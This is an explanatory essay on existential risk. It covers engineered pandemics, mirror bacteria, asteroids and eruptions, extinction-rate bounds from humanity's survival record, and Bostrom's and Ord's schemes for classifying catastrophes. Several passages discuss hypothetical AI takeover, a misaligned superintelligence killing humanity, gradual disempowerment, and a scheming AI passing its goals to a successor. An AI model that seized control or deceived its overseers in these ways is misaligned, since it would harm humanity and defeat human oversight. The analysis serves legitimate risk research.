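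International preparations for pandemics suffered setbacks in 2025 and 2026. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but postponed the rules for sharing pathogen samples and vaccines. That August, the US health department cancelled 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, which developers can design especially quickly. The United States left the WHO in January 2026.

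Stronger health systems might do little against the most extreme attacks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that raising all countries to minimum international standards would cut deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20% but reduce extinction risk by only 1%. They reasoned that an attacker capable of causing extinction would probably have planned for medical defences.

Mirror bacteria would defeat several of these defences. The enzymes that scientists use to read ordinary DNA don't work on mirror DNA, so standard sequencing could miss it. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* (2026) proposes a light-based test instead. Cooper and Sweere expect some existing antibiotics to work, but not mRNA vaccines. Antibiotics usually need the immune system's help to clear an infection, and a patient might not have that help. Cooper and Sweere consider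 environmental control close to hopeless because no one could treat entire forests and oceans.

### Engineered pandemics on the five measures

There might be no warning before a secret attack or an unnoticed laboratory accident. There would probably be more warning of mirror bacteria, because scientists would see progress towards a mirror cell in published research, unless the people building one kept their work secret.

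A contagious disease could spread around the world within weeks or months. Mirror bacteria might take longer if they grew slowly, but nobody can give a reliable timescale.

The driver of an engineered pandemic is a replicating organism, which adapts without foresight. Unlike a hostile superintelligence or upload, a virus can't wait for people to relax their precautions or search for an island it has missed. The people behind a biological attack can plan, but they have little control over how a pathogen spreads or evolves once they release it.

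In an ordinary pandemic, the point of no return would come after enormous visible damage, when too few people remained to rebuild. With mirror bacteria it could come before anyone fell ill, once the bacteria had established themselves in the wild and nobody could remove them.

Survivors of an ordinary pandemic would still have farmland, machines and written knowledge, and the disease would probably decline. Mirror bacteria could endanger people and crops indefinitely, but unlike a hostile superintelligence, they would not deliberately stop survivors from rebuilding.

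## Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards

Humans have survived asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases for at least 200,000 years, which limits how high the risk of extinction from these hazards can be. There is no such record for engineered pathogens, uploads or superintelligent AI, which earlier generations never faced. The worst natural hazards could still kill billions of people, mostly through hunger.

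### Impact and darkness

About 66 million years ago an asteroid hit what is now the Yucatán Peninsula in Mexico. *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction* (2025) puts the asteroid's diameter at 10–15 km and the crater's at about 200 km. The impact probably caused the extinction of about 75% of all species, including every dinosaur except the birds.

An asteroid travelling at 20 km a second, a typical speed, crosses the atmosphere in a few seconds. The Chicxulub asteroid dug a hole several kilometres deep and sent a hot blast, earthquake waves and a tsunami across the Gulf of Mexico. According to *Unraveling the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary event across the Gulf of Mexico* (2026), which reconstructs the sequence from rock layers in Mexico, the finest debris reached the top of the atmosphere and settled several months later. If a similar asteroid struck today, many people on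 other continents would probably survive the first day, although falling debris might start fires there.

The loss of sunlight would be a greater danger to them. Senel, Kaskes and colleagues simulated the climate after the ancient impact in *Chicxulub impact winter sustained by fine silicate dust* (2023). The dust could have stayed in the air for up to 15 years and cooled the surface by as much as 15 °C, according to the Royal Observatory of Belgium's *Dust played a major role in dinosaur demise*. Senel said in Discover's *Did a dust plume kill the dinosaurs* that dust stopped photosynthesis worldwide for almost 620 days in the model, while the effects of sulphur and soot were weaker and lasted less than six months.

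Researchers still disagree about what blocked the light. Estimates of the sulphur released have fallen to about a fifth of what earlier models assumed, which would mean a milder winter. *Global climate change driven by soot at the K-Pg boundary* (2016) presents a rival model in which soot left enough light for photosynthesis on land and at the sea surface, but not below about 50 metres. *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth* (2017) argues that a mass extinction was unlikely and happened because of where the asteroid struck. What blocked the light matters for human survival because farmers would face cold and dim light in the soot model, while nothing would grow outdoors for 20 months in the dust model.

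World grain stocks usually equal about four months of consumption. Perfect rationing could therefore feed about a fifth of the population, or 1.6 billion people, through 20 months without harvests. In practice, countries would probably hoard grain, and the cold would continue after the light returned. Livestock, fish and food grown without sunlight would help somewhat. Most people would probably starve, but extinction is much less certain.

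Smaller asteroids can also damage harvests. *Climatic and ecological responses to Bennu-type asteroid collisions* (2025) models the impact of an object about 500 metres across. In its worst case, the world cools by up to 4 °C and plant growth falls by about 36% on land and 25% in the sea. Growth on land recovers within about two years. That could cause a terrible famine, but people would still have most of their harvest.

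### Finding and deflecting asteroids

Early warning could make it possible to prevent an impact altogether. For a push along an asteroid's path, a rough rule is

distance moved ≈ 3 × change in speed × time

Changing an asteroid's velocity by one centimetre per second ten years before impact shifts its position by about 9,500 km, more than the Earth's radius. The same change one year before impact shifts it by less than 1,000 km.

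In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a 151-metre asteroid that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes. The European probe Hera arrived in November 2026 and found a crater as wide as the asteroid, according to ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026). But a ten-kilometre asteroid has about 290,000 times the volume of Dimorphos, so the same collision would barely affect it. No spacecraft is ready to deflect even a small asteroid, The Washington Times (2026) reports.

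Astronomers have found most of the large asteroids whose orbits bring them near the Earth. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 that are more than a kilometre across and estimates that about 50 remain undiscovered, so the search is roughly 95% complete. Astronomers are very unlikely to have missed a ten-kilometre asteroid, because it would be so bright. Comets from the outer solar system are harder to rule out, since astronomers may see one only a year or two before it arrives.

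The search for smaller objects is less than half finished. NASA had found 11,373 asteroids larger than 140 metres, which could destroy a city, and estimated that 14,000 remained. The US Congress had ordered it to find 90% of them by 2020. Meeting that target would take about 30 more years at the current rate, according to The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids*. By December 2026, the year's discoveries of asteroids of all sizes were a few hundred behind the previous year's.

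In October 2026 NASA was still building NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope designed to find dark asteroids and those hidden by the Sun's glare (NASA, 2026). NASA plans to launch it no earlier than September 2027. Its five-year survey should find at least two-thirds of the unknown near-Earth objects larger than 140 metres. By NASA's count, that would bring the known share of all objects this large to about 82%, so reaching 90% would require a longer mission or more discoveries from the ground.

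### The 2024 YR4 warning

A telescope in Chile first observed the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It is about 60 metres across, big enough to devastate a city. By 27 January 2025, astronomers put the chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 at 1.2%. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a worldwide group of observers, issues a warning when the chance exceeds 1% for an object larger than about ten metres. It issued this one on 29 January, according to its *2024 YR4* page. The network's *Final Notification* (2025) reports that the chance peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and had fallen to 0.004% five days later.

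The estimated chance of impact often rises and then falls sharply for an asteroid that will miss. As an invented example, suppose an asteroid is equally likely to pass through any point on a line a million kilometres long, and the Earth covers 12,700 km of that line. The chance of an impact is 1.3%. If better measurements shorten the line to 400,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the chance is zero.

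The asteroid then faded from view with a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon, and astronomers did not expect to see it again until 2028. But De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues observed it with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026, and reported the results in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026). They reduced the uncertainty about its 2032 position by a factor of 32, which ruled out an impact with the Moon. They also ruled out any impact with the Earth for the next 100 years. NASA (2026) explained that the measurements had become more precise and the orbit had not changed.

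The warning came almost eight years before the possible impact. If the asteroid had still had a 3% chance of hitting the Earth when it faded from view, governments would have had to either start work on a mission that would probably prove unnecessary or risk losing three of those years by waiting.

### Eruptions and natural pandemics

A supervolcanic eruption would also threaten people mainly through their food. Its sulphur gases form droplets high in the atmosphere that reflect sunlight, usually for a few years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, collected estimates of how often this and other natural disasters happen:

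| Event | Average interval | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid of at least 1 km | 500,000 years | 0.02% |
| Asteroid of at least 5 km | 6 million years | 0.002% |
| Eruption of at least 1,000 cubic km | 17,000 or 1.1 million years | 0.6% or 0.009% |
| Flood basalt (a vast, prolonged outpouring of lava) | 32 million years | 0.0003% |
| Dangerously close supernova | 100 million years | 0.0001% |

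The two estimates for large eruptions differ by a factor of 65, and the more recent one gives the higher frequency. Eruptions of this size do not necessarily threaten the species. The largest of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened about 74,000 years ago. Some researchers think it nearly wiped out humanity, but archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. Flood basalts are a more plausible cause of extinction, since geologists link several to mass extinctions.

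Natural pandemics are far more frequent. Influenza caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and COVID-19 followed in 2020, a rate of about one every 20 years. Only the 1918 pandemic is likely to have killed more than 1% of the world's population. No known pandemic has come close to killing everyone, so we can't calculate from past cases how often one would.

### What 200,000 years of survival imply

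Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the risk from all natural causes together, including unknown ones. If the chance of extinction is m every year, the chance of surviving t years is

(1 − m)^t ≈ e^(−mt)

The approximation is accurate when m is small. Over 200,000 years, a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 would give a survival probability of e^(−200), which is practically zero. Such a high risk is therefore incompatible with humans still being here. To find the highest risk that is compatible, one has to choose the lowest survival probability, p, that one is willing to accept, and solve for m:

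m = ln(1/p) / 200,000

If p is one in a million, m is 13.8 / 200,000, or about 1 in 14,000 a year. If p is one in ten, m is 2.3 / 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider it almost certain that the true risk is below the first limit and likely that it is below the second. A longer record gives lower limits:

| Start of the record | Years survived | Limit if p is one in a million | Limit if p is one in ten |
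|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

If the yearly extinction risk were 1 in 14,000, humans would have had a one-in-a-million chance (p) of lasting 200,000 years. This differs from the probability that the risk is that high, which also depends on how plausible such a risk seemed beforehand. The limits are upper bounds, so the real risk could be much lower. Ord estimates the total natural existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 10,000.

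The same reasoning applies to Toba. If eruptions of at least 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years, humans have lived through about 12 of them. If each had a high chance of causing human extinction, surviving them all would have been extremely unlikely.

### The survivors' objection

Only a species that has survived can do this calculation, so it would find an unbroken record of survival even if the risk had been enormous. Similarly, a survey of retired soldiers would find that none of them had died in battle. Philosophers call this bias an observation selection effect. It arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them.

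Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the length of the record is still informative. Suppose a species typically dies out after 1,000 years but typically takes a million years to develop science. The few species that develop science before dying out will nearly all do so unusually early, so their scientists will find a record of about 1,000 years. Humanity's record of 200,000 years is therefore evidence against such a high risk, even for survivors.

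They test this with a model in which science appears by chance, at a constant rate. However low that rate is, the selection effect can only raise the survival probability from e^(−mt) to

(1 + mt) × e^(−mt)

The limit of 1 in 14,000 then becomes 1 in 12,000, and the limit of 1 in 87,000 becomes roughly 1 in 50,000.

The reply fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop, because every species that developed it would have a long record of survival, whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed delay implausible, noting that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is only indirect evidence, because science also needed farming and writing. Farming began independently in several regions after the last ice age, which suggests that the climate may have held it back everywhere.

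Other species provide a better check, since their survival has little to do with whether humans could develop science. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and mammal species in general go extinct at rates well below the limits. The fossil record contains only about 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years.

### Why the method cannot cover new risks

The calculation works because humans have faced natural hazards for so long. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. With p at one in ten, surviving those years rules out only yearly extinction risks above about 2.8%, or 1 in 35. Surviving one year with AI that could do all AI research by itself would rule out only risks above 90%. Until such AI exists, there is no survival record to calculate from. A rapid takeoff is also a step risk, which comes from making a transition, so surviving a long time beforehand would be little evidence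 of how dangerous the transition is.

The lack of a limit on a new risk doesn't show that the risk is high, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. They cite President Kennedy, who put the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, the extinction risk from nuclear war that year was more than four times their highest limit for natural risks, though both Kennedy's odds and the one-in-1,000 figure are guesses.

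Modern conditions can also make an old hazard more dangerous. Air travel spreads natural diseases faster, and a government might mistake a small asteroid's explosion for a nuclear attack. The survival record still provides a baseline in these cases. For example, anyone who thinks natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must believe that modern conditions have raised the risk at least 14-fold.

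### Natural hazards on the five measures

Astronomers could probably give decades of warning of a large asteroid, but much less of a comet. Volcanoes often show signs of unrest before they erupt, but these signs don't reliably indicate how big the eruption will be. A natural pandemic may give no warning before the first person catches the disease.

An asteroid impact does its local damage within hours. The dust could spread around the world within weeks, and famine would follow over months as stored food ran out. A large eruption would probably take a similar course, while a pandemic would need time to spread from person to person.

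Physical processes drive impacts and eruptions, so stored food would be as useful in the third year of darkness as in the first, if it lasted. A natural pandemic has the same kind of driver as an engineered one.

The last chance to deflect an asteroid comes before it does any damage, but missing that chance does not make an existential catastrophe inevitable. The point of no return would come later, perhaps years into the famine caused by the impact, when too few people remained to rebuild or the survivors could no longer feed themselves.

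Outside the area of the impact or eruption, most buildings, machines and books would survive, and the sky would eventually clear. To farm again, survivors would need to have kept seeds and breeding animals through years of failed harvests, when hungry people would want to eat them.

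## Sorting catastrophes by how they end

An asteroid and a misaligned superintelligence are very different causes, but sorting by outcome groups them together because either could kill everyone. Bostrom proposed two such schemes, in 2002 and 2013, and a rapid AI takeoff is awkward to place in either.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

The 2002 scheme has four classes. Bostrom took two of their names from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", in which the world ends "Not with a bang but a whimper". The definitions rely on the idea of posthumanity, a society of beings whom technology has made much more capable and longer-lived than people today.

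| Class | Definition |
|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, by accident or on purpose |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arises, but only in a very narrow form compared with what was possible and desirable |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation arises, then gradually and irrevocably loses all or nearly all of what people value |

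Bostrom ranked 11 bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, though he meant the order mainly as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, a genetically engineered pathogen fifth, natural disease ninth, and an asteroid or comet impact tenth. In his example of a badly programmed superintelligence, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculator, killing that person in the process.

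He left out supervolcanoes as too unlikely to cause a terminal disaster. Very large eruptions may be more frequent than impacts by kilometre-wide asteroids, so the omission makes sense only if an eruption is much less likely than an impact to kill everyone.

A pandemic or an impact is a bang only if nobody survives. If a few people survived but their descendants never regained modern technology, it would be a crunch. The collapse that Kasirzadeh describes would also be a crunch if it proved permanent. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs, but he was writing 22 years before the warning about mirror bacteria, which could plausibly cause a crunch.

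Gradual disempowerment comes closest to a whimper. In Bostrom's example, uploads and AI systems can copy themselves almost instantly, so evolution speeds up. "Hobbyists", who spend some of their resources on unproductive activities they enjoy, lose ground to beings that don't. If property rights were perfectly enforced, the hobbyists would fall behind only in relative terms. Otherwise they would probably die out, and the winners might not be conscious. The match with gradual disempowerment is imperfect because a whimper begins with a posthuman civilisation, and people could lose control to AI without ever becoming posthuman.

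Bostrom suggests that preventing this whimper might require a single highest authority, which could tax the winners so that hobbyists could compete. If that authority had bad values, it could produce a shriek.

### Why superintelligence appears twice

Bostrom names three shrieks: a takeover by an enhanced upload, a "flawed superintelligence" that takes over and carries out faulty goals, and a repressive world government, which a small group could form if it controlled the first superintelligence. A rapid takeoff can therefore end in a bang or in either of the last two shrieks, depending on what the AI or its owners do with a decisive lead. Every step up to that lead may be the same in all three cases.

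Splitting one pathway between two lists distorts the ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nanotechnology has a 3% chance of causing a bang, while superintelligence has a 2% chance of causing a bang and a 2% chance of causing a shriek. Superintelligence is the greater danger, at 4% in total, but it ranks below nanotechnology in the list of bangs. Anyone deciding which of the two to work on needs the total.

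Enhanced uploads appear only as a shriek, although they improve themselves through the same feedback loop. One possible reason is that an upload that killed everyone would survive as a posthuman being. But a superintelligence would normally survive its own attack too. A bang requires the extinction of all intelligent life that originated on Earth, and a machine built on Earth that can rebuild the solar system is surely intelligent. On a strict reading, the fourth-ranked bang is therefore a bang only if the machine later stops working or if machines don't count as life. Bostrom discussed a related case in a footnote, where he classed a superintelligence that merely holds humanity back forever as a shriek, unless the machine was too limited to count as posthuman itself.

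Some slow extinctions also fit none of the categories, because Bostrom uses speed to tell bangs from whimpers but not to define crunches or shrieks. If birth rates stayed low for several centuries until the last person died, the extinction would be too slow for a bang, would leave nobody alive for a crunch, and would happen without the posthuman civilisation that a shriek or a whimper requires. Bostrom mentions a gradual loss of fertility, but only to dismiss it as too unlikely. A slow loss of control to AI could also go unclassified if people eventually died out and the machines did not count as posthuman.

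*A New Typology of Risks* (Torres, 2015) found a similar fault in a later grid by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. The grid's scale of scope runs from personal to local to global to "transgenerational". The first three steps describe how many people a risk affects at one time, while the last also describes how long the effects continue. The scale therefore can't classify an inherited mutation that harms one family for many generations. Torres solved this by measuring space and time separately. The same solution would work for outcome and speed, so that a sudden AI takeover and a gradual one could share an outcome and differ only in how long they took.

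### Technological maturity as the dividing line

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom removed speed from the definitions. The categories now depend on technological maturity, roughly the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that any civilisation could feasibly achieve. Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2024) identifies the core of the scheme as a failure to reach this state and remain in it.

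| Class | Definition | Pathways that could end here |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | A pandemic, an impact or possibly an AI that kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A pandemic, an impact or an accumulative collapse without recovery |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in an irredeemably flawed way | Takeover by AI, an upload or a small group; gradual disempowerment; unconscious emulations |
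| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then loses them | Any later disaster, such as a war between mature civilisations |

The 2013 scheme no longer requires extinction to be sudden, so a slow decline in births now has a class. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* points out that people still tend to talk about sudden events, and gives examples such as a misaligned AI turning on its makers. But in the 2013 scheme, a takeover that takes weeks and a loss of control that takes decades can both be flawed realisations. This is tidier than the 2002 scheme but less helpful for planning defences, which requires knowing which of the two to expect.

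A rapid takeoff makes the new dividing line harder to apply because civilisation could reach maturity within a few years. In the race ending of "AI 2027", an AI kills everyone. If it had already developed mature technology by then, the catastrophe would be a flawed realisation, because the extinction category covers only deaths before maturity. Otherwise it would count as extinction, provided that the AI was not part of humanity.

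### Could an AI count as humanity?

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not only *Homo sapiens*. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre he directed, it would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe if people replaced themselves with intelligent machines. It might be one if the machines had a far lower quality of life than humans.

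Definitions of existential risk vary, however. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* distinguishes two. One is based on Earth-originating intelligent life and requires a judgement about what is valuable. The other is based on the survival of our species and has objective criteria. Bostrom's 2002 paper contains both, since it also describes an existential risk as one in which "humankind as a whole is imperiled".

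Under the broad meaning, humanity includes all intelligent life from Earth, and extinction means that none of it is left. Torres (2025) points out in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that an AI that killed all eight billion people would then not have caused human extinction, because the AI would be a surviving member of humanity. Torres compares the killing to genocide rather than to the murder of everyone.

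Greaves considers a definition that requires life to be sentient as well as intelligent. If an AI kills everyone and then spreads through space, its class depends on which meaning one adopts and on what the AI is like. The table assumes that any AI that keeps going reaches technological maturity:

| What remains | If humanity means *Homo sapiens* | If it means intelligent life from Earth | If that life must also be sentient |
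|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the AI stops working | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |
| AI that isn't conscious | Extinction | Flawed realisation | Extinction |
| Conscious AI whose lives contain little of value | Extinction | Flawed realisation | Flawed realisation |
| Conscious AI whose lives go very well | Extinction | No existential catastrophe | No existential catastrophe |

Bostrom's 2013 paper follows the middle reading. One of its examples of a flawed realisation is a future in which machines replace biological intelligence but lack consciousness. Greaves adds that even an unconscious AI might go on to create huge numbers of other beings with good lives, and then its takeover need not be an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) similarly holds that human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe.

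How much this matters depends on which row of the table is likely. *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that AI systems that wiped out humanity could still build a civilisation across many galaxies, whereas an asteroid that killed all complex life would leave nothing to build one. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, replies that the result would probably be horrifying even to someone with a generous view of what alien minds might value. The reply seems stronger if the AI is misaligned. A machine whose only goal was to prove theorems would have no reason to fill space with happy beings, so a good outcome would require luck or some unknown tendency for advanced minds to have good lives.

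Torres distinguishes "going extinct", the process of dying out, from "being extinct", the condition that follows. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, all the badness of extinction lies in the process, through suffering and early death. On a further-loss view, the absence of future people is bad as well. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone, with good arguments and no coercion, not to have children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. Someone with an equivalence view, as Torres mostly has, would see nothing bad in this. On a further-loss view, it could be almost as bad as a massacre. Classifying catastrophes by their final state therefore suits people with further-loss views better than people with equivalence views, for whom how people die matters more than what is left afterwards.

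### What it means to lose potential

Both of Bostrom's schemes include futures in which people survive, so the schemes need some measure of what humanity has lost. That loss is usually described as a loss of potential, and Greaves examines three things that "potential" could mean.

Potential could be the value of the best future that is still possible. To show why this fails, Greaves imagines a world dictatorship with a "narrow escape hatch", a chance of about 1% that someone will overthrow it before humanity dies out. Suppose that a free future is worth 100 and was certain before the takeover, and that a future under the dictatorship is worth 5. The best possible future is still worth 100, so on this reading the takeover has cost humanity nothing. But the expected value of the future has fallen to

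0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95

which is a loss of 94%. An AI takeover that people had a tiny chance of reversing would raise the same problem.

Potential could also mean the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it possibly can. This reading leaves out too much, because many events are catastrophes because people are not expected to act well afterwards. The remaining reading is plain expected value, and Greaves concludes that lost potential, properly understood, means lost expected value.

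Her conclusion affects how to classify a takeoff. Suppose that a good takeoff leads to a future worth 100 and a flawed one to a future worth 10, with extinction worth nothing. If the two are equally likely, the future's expected value beforehand is 55. A flawed takeoff then destroys 82% of that value, so it is an existential catastrophe. A good one nearly doubles it, which makes it what Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt call an "existential eucatastrophe", an event about as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. But if a good takeoff has only a 1% chance, the expected value beforehand is 10.9, and a flawed takeoff destroys 8% of it. The catastrophe was then whatever made a flawed takeoff nearly certain, rather than the takeoff itself. It might have been a decision several years earlier that attracted little attention.

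Expected value also varies by degree, while Bostrom's classes need a cut-off between drastic and smaller losses. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, argues that this cut-off can mislead. In its example, the world's governments could unite to remove a 1% risk of extinction from biological weapons, but this would lock in authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable. If the future is otherwise worth 100, keeping separate governments gives an expected value of 99 and uniting them gives 95. Someone who cared only about preventing existential catastrophes would still choose to unite them, because a 5% loss is too small to count as one.

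MacAskill and Assadi think outcomes between the extremes are quite likely, because different groups may divide up the resources of space and use them well or badly. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Against Maxipok* defends a weaker form of the sharp division. The reader suspects that most lock-ins that lead away from the best futures would leave less than a tenth of the value, which would make them existential catastrophes. This is plausible for a superintelligence with arbitrary goals, but less so for a takeoff that leaves several governments or companies in control, each with its own share of the future.

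### Whose values define a catastrophe

Cremer and Kemp object that defining catastrophe by lost value makes everyone's future depend on one group's idea of what is valuable. They call that idea the "techno-utopian approach", which holds that enhanced, posthuman lives could be better than ours, aims to create as much total well-being as possible, and gives enormous weight to the distant future.

Their clearest example is a society that lives sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major technological progress. Under the 2013 scheme, this counts as permanent stagnation and is therefore an existential catastrophe, as extinction in a nuclear war would be. Cremer and Kemp suspect that few people would agree. They cite a survey in which under a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of a transhumanist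 association in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men. These figures show that the approach has an unusual group of supporters, but not that other people would reject it. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many would accept it.

One reply to their example does not depend on valuing posthuman lives. Ord estimates the natural risk at 1 in 10,000 per century. Over a billion years, or ten million centuries, a society that never reduced this risk would expect about 1,000 fatal disasters and would have practically no chance of surviving. Its chance of lasting even a million years would be about 37%. Anyone who wants humanity to last that long therefore has a reason to want better technology. However, this justifies only enough technology to keep people safe, which may be far less than technological maturity.

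Ord tries to avoid choosing one group's values by leaving humanity's potential undefined. He suggests first reducing existential risk to a low level and then holding a "Long Reflection", in which people would work out together what their potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that this is circular, because nobody can tell whether the risk is low without knowing what is at risk. The circularity matters less for extinction, which would end nearly every future that anyone might want. Cremer and Kemp accept this, but expect people to disagree about which futures are worth protecting.

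Greaves's analysis suggests another defence, that a definition based on value need not specify what is valuable. A utilitarian and someone who cares mainly about freedom could both use it and reach different verdicts. Cremer and Kemp think this neutrality is dangerous in practice because researchers may fill in their own values without noticing. They credit Bostrom's openly transhumanist definition with at least making its assumptions easy to see and reject.

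Their solution is to separate the ethics of extinction, and of different kinds of society, from the study of how extinctions and global catastrophes might happen. Greaves similarly recommends that scientific work let value judgements guide the choice of scenarios, then study each scenario in more neutral terms. This works well for an AI that might kill everyone, since researchers can investigate how it could do so without agreeing on why it would be bad. It is harder for a shriek, because if people lived comfortably under an AI that made every important decision, no factual study could settle whether that was a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with dystopias that most theories of value would reject. That would cover a permanent AI-backed tyranny, but perhaps not a comfortable loss of control.

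The disagreement affects decisions about whether to build superintelligence. A permanent worldwide ban would prevent a rapid takeoff, but if technological maturity required superintelligence, the ban would also cause permanent stagnation. The Future of Humanity Institute states that a permanent failure to develop advanced technology would be an existential catastrophe. People who share Cremer and Kemp's doubts could consider the same ban a success. A temporary pause would not create this conflict, because humanity could still reach maturity later.

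## Sorting catastrophes by source and probability

Sorting catastrophes by outcome can put a single AI takeoff in several classes, depending on what the AI does after it takes control. Sorting by source puts it in one, because the class depends on what starts the catastrophe. It also lets researchers give each source a probability. In the best-known estimates, by Toby Ord, AI is 1,000 times as likely as all natural hazards combined to cause an existential catastrophe in the next century. But the natural figure is based partly on records of past disasters and the AI figure is a judgement, so it isn't obvious what the ratio between them means.

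### Natural, present and future risks

*Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 essay collection that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, has one part on risks from nature and two on risks from people, one for unintended consequences and the other for hostile acts. It puts asteroids and supervolcanoes under nature, nuclear war under hostile acts, and Yudkowsky's chapter on AI under unintended consequences. That placement fits a takeoff in which a misaligned system escapes its makers' control, but a government using obedient AI to seize power would be a hostile act. A chapter on plagues is also under unintended consequences, although most plagues in history began naturally. *Extinction of the human species*, a more recent review, keeps the basic division, loosely grouping threats into exogenous ones, such as an asteroid impact, and human-caused ones, such as war.

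In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divides human-caused risks into present and future ones instead of sorting them by intention. He classes nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage as present risks, and engineered pandemics and "unaligned" AI as future ones. This boundary moves as technology develops. AI that speeds up AI research was a future risk in 2020, but by October 2026 METR was measuring its effect at Anthropic.

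Ord separately lists three outcomes that count as existential catastrophes: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia. He divides dystopias by who wants them. Nobody might want the dystopia, but people can't coordinate to change it, as in gradual disempowerment. A small group might force it on everyone else, as an enhanced upload or the leaders of an AI-enabled coup could. Or most people might want it by mistake, for example if they upload themselves without realising that the emulations aren't conscious. Rule by a misaligned AI fits this division less well, because the dystopia would come from the AI's goals rather than from what any people want.

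### Ord's estimates

Because Ord keeps source and outcome apart, each of his estimates covers every existential outcome that a source could lead to. This avoids the problem with Bostrom's 2002 lists, which split superintelligence between bangs and shrieks. The main estimates for the next 100 years are:

| Source | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
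| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| All risks | 1 in 6 |

Ord groups natural pandemics with human-caused risks, since farming, cities and air travel affect how diseases emerge and spread. His total for natural risks therefore excludes them. Including them would double that total to about 1 in 5,000.

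Ord has no entry for uploading, which would have to go under other human-caused risks unless an upload counts as unaligned AI. An AI-enabled coup would also go there, since the AI would be doing what its owners wanted. Ord gives no separate figure for a rapid takeoff either. His 1 in 10 covers misaligned AI at any takeoff speed, so quoting it as the risk from a rapid takeoff overstates his estimate.

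Ord warned readers not to treat his estimates as precise or completely objective, but *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that people may anchor on them anyway.

Ord has not published new numbers since. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, he said that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while the news on pandemics and AI was mixed. He had rounded most of the original figures to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed by that much. He found language models reassuring in some ways, because they were not inherently agents and had learned a lot about human values from human writing. But he was worried because the largest technology companies were now racing each other.

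In the same talk Ord suggested that language models might level off near human ability, because they learn from human writing. By July 2026 AI had disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, reports that Ord was impressed, but still thought an intelligence explosion improbable and called for a moratorium on superintelligence. His concern about AI doesn't depend on the fastest kind of takeoff, because he thinks even a temporary acceleration would be dangerous. Capabilities could advance faster than safety research, a scheming system could pass its goals on to the successor it designed, and society could miss the smaller accidents that normally lead to regulation.

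### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

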